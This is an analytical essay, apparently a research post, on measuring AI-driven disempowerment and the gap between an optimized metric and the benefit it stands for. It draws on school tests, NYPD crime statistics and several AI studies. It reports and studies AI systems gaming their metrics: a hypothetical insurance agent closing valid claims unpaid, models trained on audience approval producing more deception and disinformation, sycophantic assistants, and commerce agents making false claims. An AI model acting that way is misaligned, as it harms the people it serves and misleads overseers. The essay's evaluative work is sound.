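| Three people, after automation removes two seats | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems with votes | 16 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Five people choosing from a list that an AI system drew up | 16 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

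With two AI systems on the committee, there are still ten coalitions of the same size as before, but only one consists entirely of people. If both systems come from the same developer and always vote alike, they lose only when all three people vote against them.

The last row is the most worrying because counting votes can't reveal the problem. If the system leaves the more generous settlements off the list, five people will still vote freely, but only among the stingy ones. To detect this, an analyst would have to ask which coalitions could obtain each possible policy, including policies that never reached the committee. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, since people don't know about the options they never see. Meta's text tool involves a mild form of agenda control, although advertisers can always write their own lines.

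Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A company whose founder makes every decision also fits that description, so the number and size of coalitions mean little unless we know who is in them. People with the formal power to block a decision may also not use it. Each of the insurer's 15,000 reviewed decisions requires a human signature, so formally no AI system can approve one alone, but the planted errors show that in 70% of cases the reviewer would sign despite an error. The two methods therefore work best together, because identifying coalitions shows who could block a decision and planting errors shows whether they would. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making, and Moon and Boudreaux also advise organizations to check whether they could restore human decision-making.

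### Delegation that helps people

A serious objection to this is that people can hand over many decisions and be better off. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. Many would say the AI was doing valuable work for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI, similarly holds that deferring to an AI system is neither a problem in itself nor a sign of one.

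The objection holds for adoption figures and partly for the effective delegation share. Discounting for failed review separates people who could catch a bad decision from people who couldn't, but someone with an excellent accountant may check nothing for twenty years and still be well served. Unlike a victim of proxy displacement, the accountant's client can ask for something different and get it. An auditor could test for this directly. For example, the insurer's managers might ask the agent to treat flood victims more generously, and the auditor would then check whether its decisions changed or whether it went on closing tickets as before.

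The same post suggests some evidence that is easier to gather, including interviews with users and tests of whether people can predict what a system will do. Prediction matters because formal control is of little use without it. The author argues that you wouldn't be particularly empowered if an AI gave you a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons. Self-reports are harder to rely on. In the Economic Index survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated more also expected AI to improve their pay and job security, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic notes that skills can erode even while people report learning more, so the survey doesn't rule out that its most satisfied users are becoming less able to do without Claude.

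### What would favour each explanation

The insurer's 55.5% doesn't support one explanation over the other. A rise to 65% over a year wouldn't do much to distinguish them, because people will give AI more work as it gets cheaper and better, whether or not anyone is losing control. If such a rise had, say, a 90% chance under ordinary gaming and a 95% chance under the gradual-failure story, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06.

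Changes in the share and the catch rate are more informative after a known failure. Suppose the insurer discovers that its agent has been closing tickets on valid claims without paying them. If this is ordinary gaming, the insurer should leave a smaller share of those decisions to the agent, and the catch rate should recover. If the share instead kept rising before anyone had repaired the failure, that would favour the gradual-failure story, especially if higher-stakes decisions were moving to the agent and reviewers were catching fewer of the subtle errors. The evidence would be stronger if managers said they wanted to pull back but couldn't because of their competitors.

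Even this pattern can have an innocent explanation. As Shah argued about predictive policing, a flawed system may still do better than the people it replaced, and a company that knows this can reasonably expand its use before fixing every fault. Anthropic's response to its own test is similarly ambiguous. After finding that people caught few dangerous commands, it made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026. An institution capable of repair should replace a safeguard that doesn't work. But the change also moves a check from people to a machine, as Christiano's story would lead us to expect, and by the definition used here it raises effective delegation whether or not users are safer.

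The effective delegation share also doesn't measure whether delegated decisions turn out well, and better data won't change that. If the insurer's agent closed 60,000 tickets a month with nobody checking, the share would be the same whether it solved every customer's problem or none of them.

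## Measuring the gap between a metric and the benefit it stands for

To find out whether those 60,000 closed tickets help customers, the insurer needs a second measure that its agent isn't trying to raise. The carry-over ratio is the gain on this independent measure divided by the gain on the optimized metric, with both in standard deviations. We coined the name, but education researchers have made the same kind of comparison since the 1990s to check whether rising test scores mean that children are learning more.

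### Calculating the carry-over ratio

The insurer first states the intended benefit in a form that could be false while the metric rises. "Customers with valid claims get what they are owed within 60 days" is better than the overly vague "good service" because an agent can close a ticket without making it true.

Next it chooses an independent measure. Suppose a separate team picks customers at random from everyone who opened a ticket, contacts them 60 days later and finds out whether their original problem was solved. The team works blind, without knowing whether the agent or a staff member handled the case, or which version of the agent was running. The results never reach the people or programs that train the agent.

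The analyst then puts the two measures on a common scale by dividing each change by that measure's standard deviation between offices. Suppose the insurer's regional offices close an average of 1,000 tickets a week, with a standard deviation of 100, and the follow-up finds that 70% of problems are solved, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Closing 50 more tickets a week is then a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, and a rise of three percentage points in solved problems is a gain of 0.3. The analyst keeps both standard deviations fixed at their starting values. The ratio of the two gains would be meaningless if one standard deviation measured differences between offices and the other measured differences between individual customers.

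Finally, the insurer recalculates the ratio each time it increases the optimization pressure. Here it retrains the agent on closed tickets three times.

| Retraining round | Tickets closed per week | Problems solved | Gain in closed tickets | Gain in solved problems | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 70% | | | |
| 1 | 1,050 | 73% | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 74% | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
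| 3 | 1,150 | 73% | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The fall from 0.6 to −0.2 matters more than any single value. A ratio of 0.6 could arise because the agent is gaming its metric, or only because the follow-up measures the benefit imperfectly. A different choice of standard deviation would also multiply all three ratios by the same amount. Neither problem can explain why the ratio fell, as long as the follow-up stays the same. The total over all three rounds is also misleading, because it hides the harm done in the latest round. Closed tickets rose by 1.5 standard deviations and solved problems by 0.3, which gives a ratio of 0.2 and leaves customers better off than at the start.

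Hanson's default is that losses to agents grow in step with what people gain from them, which implies a flat ratio. A falling ratio counts against that default, but it fits both ordinary gaming and the gradual-failure story until the insurer revises the metric, for example by rewarding only tickets that customers don't reopen. A recovery to about 0.6 would then point to ordinary gaming. Recoveries to only 0.4 after one revision and 0.2 after the next would point to the gradual-failure story.

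Sampling error can easily hide such a pattern. If the team contacts 400 customers in each wave, chance will typically shift the measured change by about three percentage points, as much as the largest change in the table. The team would need about 2,000 customers per wave to distinguish the gain in the first round from the loss in the third. The analyst should also ignore rounds in which the number of closed tickets hardly changed, because dividing by a number close to zero produces erratic ratios.

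### School tests in Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. The results also affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and in some cases what it paid them. Scores rose so quickly that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked them against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to a sample of students across the country.

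NAEP has most of the properties an independent measure needs. Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own students, and its questions had much the same format and content every year. Trained administrators, rather than classroom teachers, give NAEP, and nobody's pay depends on it. Each student answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than a teacher could easily drill. But it doesn't run every year, covers few grades, and gives no results for individual schools. Students may also try less hard when nothing is at stake, but Klein and colleagues expected this effect to be fairly constant over time, in which case it wouldn't distort the trend.

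Pass rates can mislead, so the gains here are in standard deviations. One test may be harder to pass than another, and a pass rate ignores students who improve but stay well below the pass mark. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. For comparison, smaller classes in Tennessee raised third graders' reading scores by about 0.25. On NAEP, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.13 and students of color gained 0.15. The carry-over ratio was about 0.4 for white students (0.13 ÷ 0.31) and as low as 0.3 for students of color (0.15 ÷ 0.49).

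Even these ratios overstate what the Texas system achieved, because reading scores rose across the country. White fourth graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more than white fourth graders nationally, which reduces their ratio to about 0.26. Students of color in Texas made a large gain on TAAS, but on NAEP they gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere. The state's education commissioner had credited Texas with closing the gap between minority and majority students, a claim that the TAAS scores supported but the NAEP reading scores didn't. An insurer should likewise calculate its ratio separately for different groups of customers, since a gap between the metric and the benefit may appear first among those least likely to complain.

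The results were better in fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than students nationally. Their gains on TAAS, the state test, were much larger, though measured over slightly different years. Texas students probably did learn more mathematics, but not as much more as their TAAS scores suggested.

A gap between two tests doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, because they may measure different skills. The conclusion also depends on the comparison chosen. A few months before the paper by Klein and colleagues, another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had used NAEP to praise Texas. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that Klein's paper, which came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, seemed to contradict Grissmer's. Texas could do well in Grissmer's analysis and badly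 in Klein's because Grissmer's team compared states after adjusting for students' backgrounds, while Klein's team checked whether NAEP confirmed the gains on the state's own test.

Kentucky's high-stakes test, KIRIS, raised the same question. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron investigated how much of the large gains reflected real learning. Klein and colleagues cite that study among the evidence that high stakes can narrow teaching and distort scores. Koretz, Barron and colleagues had also surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The teachers attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

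The discrepancy between state tests and NAEP has lasted some thirty years, even though states often replace their tests. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which covers all fifty states and Washington DC, estimates that state tests overstated two-year trends on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations on average between 2009 and 2024. Earlier studies with fewer states put the figure at about 0.08, both in the 1990s and between 2003 and 2005. The methods differ, so the decline may not be real, but the discrepancy doesn't seem to have grown. This looks like ordinary gaming that institutions tolerate, and it gives us a baseline from a period when AI had little to do with it.

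Independent measures can also be unreliable. According to reardon and colleagues, about half the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends is noise. State scores are biased but more precise, so a bias-corrected estimate from them sometimes predicts the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own results do. The insurer could similarly combine its closed-ticket figures with a small follow-up survey. But this works only while the bias is stable, and under the gradual-failure story the bias would keep growing.

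### CompStat's 80% and 42%

Clarke took the two CompStat figures, 80% and about 40%, from a podcast, but the original source differs. The 80% is the New York police department's figure for the fall in index crime, a group of serious offences, since 1990, not in a single year. The lower figure comes from a survey, not interviews. Eterno and Silverman report in *Recent editorial Policing by the Numbers in The New York Times* (2012) that they emailed 4,069 retired officers and received 1,962 replies. About 60% of respondents lacked confidence in the official figure. Of these, 89% thought crime had fallen by less than the department claimed, and on average they put the fall at 42%.

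The 42% is therefore the average impression of about half the respondents, all of whom already doubted the official number. Some had retired long before CompStat began in 1994. Eterno and Silverman point out that 42% almost exactly matches the national fall in crime over the same period. The match might support the estimate, but the officers may have had the national figure in mind when they answered.

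If we accept both figures, the carry-over ratio is 42 ÷ 80, or about 0.5. An 80% fall leaves 20 crimes for every 100 in 1990, while a 42% fall leaves 58, so the true level of crime would be nearly three times the official one, a gap that would be hard to hide. Fuller notes in *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* that systematic manipulation seems at odds with criminologist Franklin Zimring's research on New York's decline in crime. Eterno and Silverman also accept that serious crime fell very substantially, according to a Rutgers review of their book, *The Crime Numbers Game*. The survey is therefore good evidence that a gap exists but poor evidence of its size.

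The survey is more useful for showing how manipulation changed as pressure rose. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, grouped 1,770 of the respondents by when they retired. The officers rated different kinds of management pressure from 1 (least) to 10 (most) and reported whether they personally knew of crime reports changed to make the numbers look better.

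| Retired | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade crimes | Pressure to report accurately | Knew of altered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993, before CompStat | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 | 30.3% |
| 1994–2001 | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 | 34.5% |
| 2002–2012 | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 | 55.5% |

In CompStat's early years, managers pushed harder for both lower crime and accurate records, and officers' knowledge of altered reports hardly rose. After 2001, the pressure for lower crime kept rising while the pressure for accuracy fell, and more than half of the officers surveyed knew of manipulation. This suggests the harm depends on how hard an institution pushes its metric relative to how hard it protects the measurement. The survey can't establish this on its own, because the officers were volunteers recalling events from years before, and some of their knowledge may have been second-hand.

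Hospital records provide a check on police crime figures that doesn't depend on officers' memories. Eterno and colleagues report that emergency-room visits for assault in New York rose 90%, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in crime. Police commanders don't control hospital counts, although a change in how hospitals coded injuries, or in who went to emergency rooms, could also have raised them. Surveys of victims are another check, since they include crimes that people never report to the police. In 2024, victims reported only about 30% of some 13.1 million property crimes, according to R Street's *Crime is falling, officials say — victims claim reporting isn’t worth it*.

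### When pushing a proxy does harm

Some of the gain in Texas was real, but in the insurer's third round, raising the metric made customers worse off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) tries to state the conditions for such a reversal. It describes the world as a list of features, such as how quickly a claim is settled and how carefully someone checks it. The true benefit depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and a limited budget prevents anyone from raising all of them indefinitely.

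They prove that once the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If any effort were still going into a feature the proxy leaves out, moving that effort to one it includes would raise the proxy further.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with an example that we can adapt to the insurer. Call speed x and care y. The true benefit is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can fall below zero, and the budget allows any combination for which

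2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The insurer starts with speed and care both at 3. The start and end points in the table below come from Neth, and we calculated the steps between them for one possible path.

| Speed (the proxy) | Care | True benefit | Change in benefit per unit of added speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | −1.4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | −4.9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | about −12 |

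At first the insurer has spare budget, so it can add speed without losing care, and the whole gain carries over to the benefit. After that, adding speed means reducing care. Each extra unit of speed takes away more care than the one before, so the last column falls rapidly. It turns negative while the benefit is still at least as high as at the start, so an analyst who tracked it would have a warning before customers were worse off than when they began.

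People don't necessarily end up worse off when every neglected feature hits its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that for any level of benefit, moving far enough in any one direction either exceeds the budget or drops the benefit below that level. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes the benefit below any given level, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough.

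Neth thinks this condition is too weak because neglected features may not be able to fall far. If the insurer had started with speed and care both at 2, its benefit would have risen from 4 to 4.25, because care can't go below zero. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if the best achievable outcome keeps at least one neglected feature above its minimum, and it implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every achievable outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. It implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The insurer that starts at 3 and 3 meets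 this condition, since no outcome without care gives a benefit above 4.25, but the insurer that starts at 2 and 2 does not.

Actual Balance seems the most useful in practice of these conditions, because an institution can check it roughly before deploying anything. The insurer would ask whether customers would be worse off than today if claims were handled as fast as possible and with no care. If so, it needs either an independent measure or a minimum level of care. In the example, a regulator who required care of at least 2 would keep the benefit from falling below its starting level of 6.

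These results concern only the long run and don't show how quickly the harm arrives. The model also leaves out uncertainty and outside events. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires people to know only whether the true benefit is rising or falling, which the sign of the carry-over ratio can show even when the ratio's size is uncertain. He acknowledges that even this is hard to know, because effects may be delayed and other causes may be at work.

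### The best-of-n curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar reversal in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimization pressure. The true reward followed the curve

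R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence, of how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The constant a describes how well the proxy works at first, and b describes how quickly it gets worse.

With the illustrative constants a = 1 and b = 0.1, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would require choosing among about 200 billion answers. At the peak, each unit of d has produced 0.5 units of true reward on average, but a small further increase adds nothing. The insurer should therefore calculate its ratio for each round as well as for the total.

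The insurer's figures fit the same curve if d is the total gain in closed tickets. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the total gain in solved problems is 0.3 after the first round, 0.4 after the second and 0.3 after the third. A fourth round would have a ratio of −0.6 and bring the total gain back to zero. The fit is exact only because we chose ratios that fall in equal steps, but the example shows how a few rounds of data could help an institution decide when to stop, which here should have been after the second round.

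In the 2022 experiment, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one model optimizes an imperfect copy of another model's scoring, and real benefits may behave differently. It also shows that the ratio can fall without any loss of control, because the researchers could change or stop the selection at any time.

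### Why satisfaction ratings may fail

Asking customers how satisfied they are is the easiest check on closed tickets, but it doesn't reliably show whether they benefited. Many developers train models on people's ratings, which makes satisfaction part of the optimized metric. Even an agent that has never trained on ratings can influence them. If it politely tells a customer that her policy doesn't cover flood damage when it does, she may give it five stars because she doesn't know the insurer owes her money.

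*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence from 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, used an automated tool to rate the conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Examples included Claude confirming elaborate stories of persecution and writing romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

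In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given immediately can't capture such later regret. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer and so can serve as a reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more disempowerment potential.

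The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and people who leave feedback may not be typical users. As the researchers say, the ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. This kind of comparison also cannot show that the disempowering content caused the higher ratings.

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) are better suited to showing cause. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Satisfaction is therefore a poor independent measure of benefit wherever an agent can please people without helping them.

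With a contaminated measure, the insurer would miss the pattern it is looking for. If satisfaction rose by 0.4 standard deviations in each round, the carry-over ratio based on satisfaction would stay at 0.8 while the ratio based on the blind follow-up fell below zero. Factual questions are safer. The answer to "Did the payment arrive, and how much was it?" is harder to influence than the answer to "How did we do?", and the insurer can check it against its payment records and the policy.

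### Choosing an independent measure

Blind follow-up is expensive, and customers may not know what their policy entitles them to. The main alternatives have weaknesses of their own.

| Method | How the insurer could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed outcomes | Count claims that customers win on appeal within a year | Results arrive after the agent has changed |
| Random audits | Have outside experts decide a random sample of claims again | Auditors may see only what the agent recorded |
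| Holdout groups | Leave a random 5% of customers with human staff | Someone still has to measure how each group fares |
| Willingness to pay | Test how much more customers would pay to keep the service | Customers can't price harm they haven't noticed |

Delayed outcomes are hard to fake because the agent has usually finished its work before they appear. But they are poorly suited to systems that change quickly. At Cursor's fastest pace, a new version every five hours, an outcome measured after 60 days would arrive 288 versions late. Developers may also be tempted to train on a delayed outcome because it is a good measure, but it would then no longer be an independent one.

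Random audits are faster and can show what went wrong, but they depend on access and complete records. Eterno and colleagues describe a New York police officer's recordings in which supervisors told whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who wouldn't return to the station. An audit of written reports would miss those robberies. In 2005, the chair of the city's anti-corruption commission resigned after the department refused to let him see its crime reports and the mayor rejected his appeal. A later panel of former prosecutors reviewed the department's auditing system but didn't examine the written complaints. The insurer's auditors should therefore read files and also contact customers, including people who gave up before anyone recorded a claim.

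Willingness to pay is harder to inflate than a rating because people have to give something up. But a customer who doesn't know that the agent underpaid her will pay just as much for the service as before. Richer customers also count for more, and people may keep paying for a bad service because leaving is difficult. The method works much better for benefits that customers can judge for themselves, such as convenience, than for fair treatment of claims.

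Unlike the other methods, a holdout group shows what would have happened without the agent. This matters for an insurer because Neth's worry about outside causes is a practical one. Suppose a bad storm season makes claims harder to settle in the third round, and solved problems fall by one percentage point among the agent's customers but by four points among those served by human staff. The carry-over ratio is still −0.2, but the agent's customers did three points better than the comparison group, so the storm probably caused the fall, not the retraining. The comparison gets weaker if the human staff lose their skills or start to rely on the agent's advice. Some managers will also object to withholding a service they believe is better, or to testing one that may be worse. Even so, a small holdout combined with blind follow-up is probably the insurer's best option, because the follow-up measures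 what happened to customers and the holdout helps to show why.

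## What measured gaps in AI systems show so far

The insurer could retrain its agent three times and follow up with its customers after each round. Researchers who study real AI systems rarely have that much control. They may have a good independent measure but only one level of optimization pressure, or several generations of a tool but no metric that the tool was trained to raise. Any gap they find could therefore have causes other than gaming. A later stage of the work may be a bottleneck, the benefit may arrive after the study ends, the independent measure may be poor, or the gap may predate the AI system.

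### Models trained to win over simulated audiences

In the experiment closest to Christiano's story, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters. As each character, it read two competing messages, wrote out its thoughts and picked a message.

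El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages, the audience of 20 characters votes, and the model learns to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages, so that it can learn why one won. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

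The optimized metric was a trained model's win rate against its untrained version with this audience, minus the 50% expected from an even match. A 6.3% gain in "sales" therefore means that the trained model won 56.3% of the contests, which involved no real purchases. For the independent measure, GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged false or harmful content.

In their summary, El and Zou report 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The full results are more mixed. The table lists the gain in wins, in percentage points, and then the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

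| Model and training | Sales: gain | Sales: misleading | Elections: gain | Elections: disinformation | Social media: gain | Social media: disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% | | 5.70% | | 1.66% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 1.43% | +2.41 | 6.97% | +5.44 | 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 1.27% | +3.04 | 7.23% | +7.51 | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% | | 5.08% | | 7.78% |
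| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.41% | +4.16 | 6.41% | +2.82 | 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.60% | +4.87 | 6.41% | +2.43 | 5.53% |

Two of the three headline results pair a gain from one model with a rise in misleading content from a differently trained one. In sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misleading pitches by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misleading pitches comes from Llama after text feedback. In elections, the gain comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. Taking both figures from the same model makes the sales result look weaker, but not the election result, since the Llama model that gained 4.9 points also produced 26.2% more disinformation.

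Some of the percentages also come from small counts. Each test used 1,024 messages, so the 14.0% rise is from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27. GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 of them, so a rise of four is within the grader's own variation. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable, because flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 and repeated grading of the trained model's posts barely changed the count.

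By contrast, Llama's posts won more attention after both kinds of training but contained less disinformation, so the gap narrowed. One possible reason is that the two models started with very different rates of disinformation. After text feedback, about 5% of posts from each contained disinformation, perhaps because the audience rewarded a similar style from both. If so, training on audience approval could raise or lower a model's honesty depending on how honest it was at the start.

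Training may also cause some harm unrelated to winning. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about nine to fifteen, while its sales success hardly changed. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning a small model on its own writing. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two.

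El and Zou trained each model on its data once and did not measure what happened after a second or third round. They report that harm rose along with success in eight of ten comparisons, but each comparison covers one untrained model and two training methods, so it doesn't show what happens as optimization pressure on one agent gradually increases.

The data does illustrate why competition could make things worse. When the two trained versions of Llama competed for sales, they were only about half a point apart. If two sellers both trained their models, neither would gain much on the other, but their customers would read slightly more misleading pitches. Either seller would fall behind if it alone stopped training, at least with this audience.

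#### What a simulated audience leaves out

El and Zou tested the sales gain with human participants. In 925 comparisons, participants chose the trained Llama model's description 520 times (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that the optimized metric measured something real about persuasion. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, without spending money or receiving the product. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing didn't mention silicone. A real customer who gets a case made of something else can return it and leave a bad review. A seller who trained on returns as well as sales might therefore get a more honest model.

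El and Zou accept that real users might penalize fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. They also note that AI assistants may soon do much of the buying, in which case simulated customers would represent real ones fairly well. This is a reasonable reply for predicting sales, but not for measuring benefit, because the purchase still affects the person it was made for.

The harm scores also have problems. El and Zou labelled 20 messages by hand for each kind of harm and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 in most categories, but on only 16 for posts that encourage unsafe behaviour. This agreement is decent, but ten clean messages per category are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one or two percent, which would be as large as some of the rates in the table. El and Zou also count populist rhetoric as a harm, which many candidates would dispute.

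El and Zou got substantially different results when they repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education and income instead of a life story. The models still won more often after training. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation showed no average change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by an average of 9.2%, compared with 71.1% in the original experiment. The 188.6% figure therefore reflects one model and one invented audience as much as it reflects engagement.

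No other team appears to have published a direct replication. Two papers from 2026 study similar pressures without training models on results. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports, from 3,600 trials set in fictional companies, that prompting models to pursue profit makes them more permissive. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed each other, and the researchers did nothing to provoke misaligned messages. A classifier still marked 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims that the agents could have checked.

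In the second result, agents misled each other in a competitive setting without any training on sales. This matters for El and Zou's interpretation, because a rate of false claims after training should be compared with that baseline, not with zero. The misaligned emails became less common as each run went on, and more capable models were no more or less likely to send them. Neither pattern suggests a gap that keeps growing by itself, though agents low on stock did mislead more often, as one might expect if pressure matters.

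### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Social media companies trained systems on measured behaviour and deployed them to millions of people well before language models could write advertisements. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) checked whether users wanted the tweets this system chose.

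Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Their answers are a fairly good independent measure because Twitter rarely observed such answers and so had to rank mainly on behaviour.

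Twitter's own experiments had already found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Users' ratings of the tweets rose much less clearly. They rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but its political tweets 0.18 lower. As with the Texas reading scores, the average hides the group for which the metric and the benefit diverged. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed far more anger than the chronological ones (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37).

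We can't calculate a carry-over ratio from this study because it doesn't measure the gain in engagement in standard deviations. It also can't show whether the gap was growing, because it covers one version of the algorithm at one time, and Twitter did not vary how strongly the algorithm optimized for engagement.

The algorithm showed users more anger than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, so their choice of accounts can't fully explain the anger they saw. The comparison probably understates the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts it shows them and writers learn what it promotes. Over the years, some of its effect will therefore have reached the chronological feed too.

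It is less certain whether the ratings measure benefit. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from the tweets each user had rated most highly. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A platform that trained on these ratings might give people a calmer feed but a more one-sided view of politics. People may want that, but it isn't obviously good for them or anyone else. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so they couldn't test whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from the other side.

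The effects measured in the audit could grow or shrink over time. Users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the posts the algorithm chose, but they reported this immediately. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, with follow-ups between two weeks and three months, in which ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups. Those experiments couldn't detect changes in what people post across a whole platform. The audit is therefore good evidence that an engagement metric can select posts people say they don't want, but weak evidence about lasting harm. Users who disliked the result could also switch to the chronological feed, so the failure was still easy for individuals to correct.

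### Purchases that advertising takes credit for

Online advertising has an unusually good independent measure because a platform can decide at random who sees an advertisement. Platforms usually report credited conversions, meaning purchases by people who recently saw or clicked on an advertisement. Some of those people would have bought the product anyway. A platform can find out how many by counting purchases in a holdout group that never sees the advertisement.

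Suppose a million people see an advertisement for shoes, 20,000 of them buy a pair within a week, and the platform credits all those purchases to the advertisement. In a holdout group of 100,000 similar people who don't see it, 1,800 buy a pair. At that rate, 18,000 of the million would have bought shoes anyway, so the advertisement caused about 2,000 purchases, a tenth of the number credited to it.

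If the platform then trains its system harder on credited conversions, the easiest way to raise them is to find people who are already about to buy shoes. Credited purchases might rise to 30,000 while purchases in a matching holdout rise to 2,800 per 100,000. The metric reported to the advertiser would be up by half, without anyone lying to a customer, but the advertisement would still cause only 2,000 purchases.

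These numbers are invented, and Meta's trial of AdLlama can't supply real ones because it randomized advertisers instead of viewers and counted clicks. Advertising offers a good experimental design here but no measured trend. A platform could measure one by running a holdout test every time it retrained the same system.

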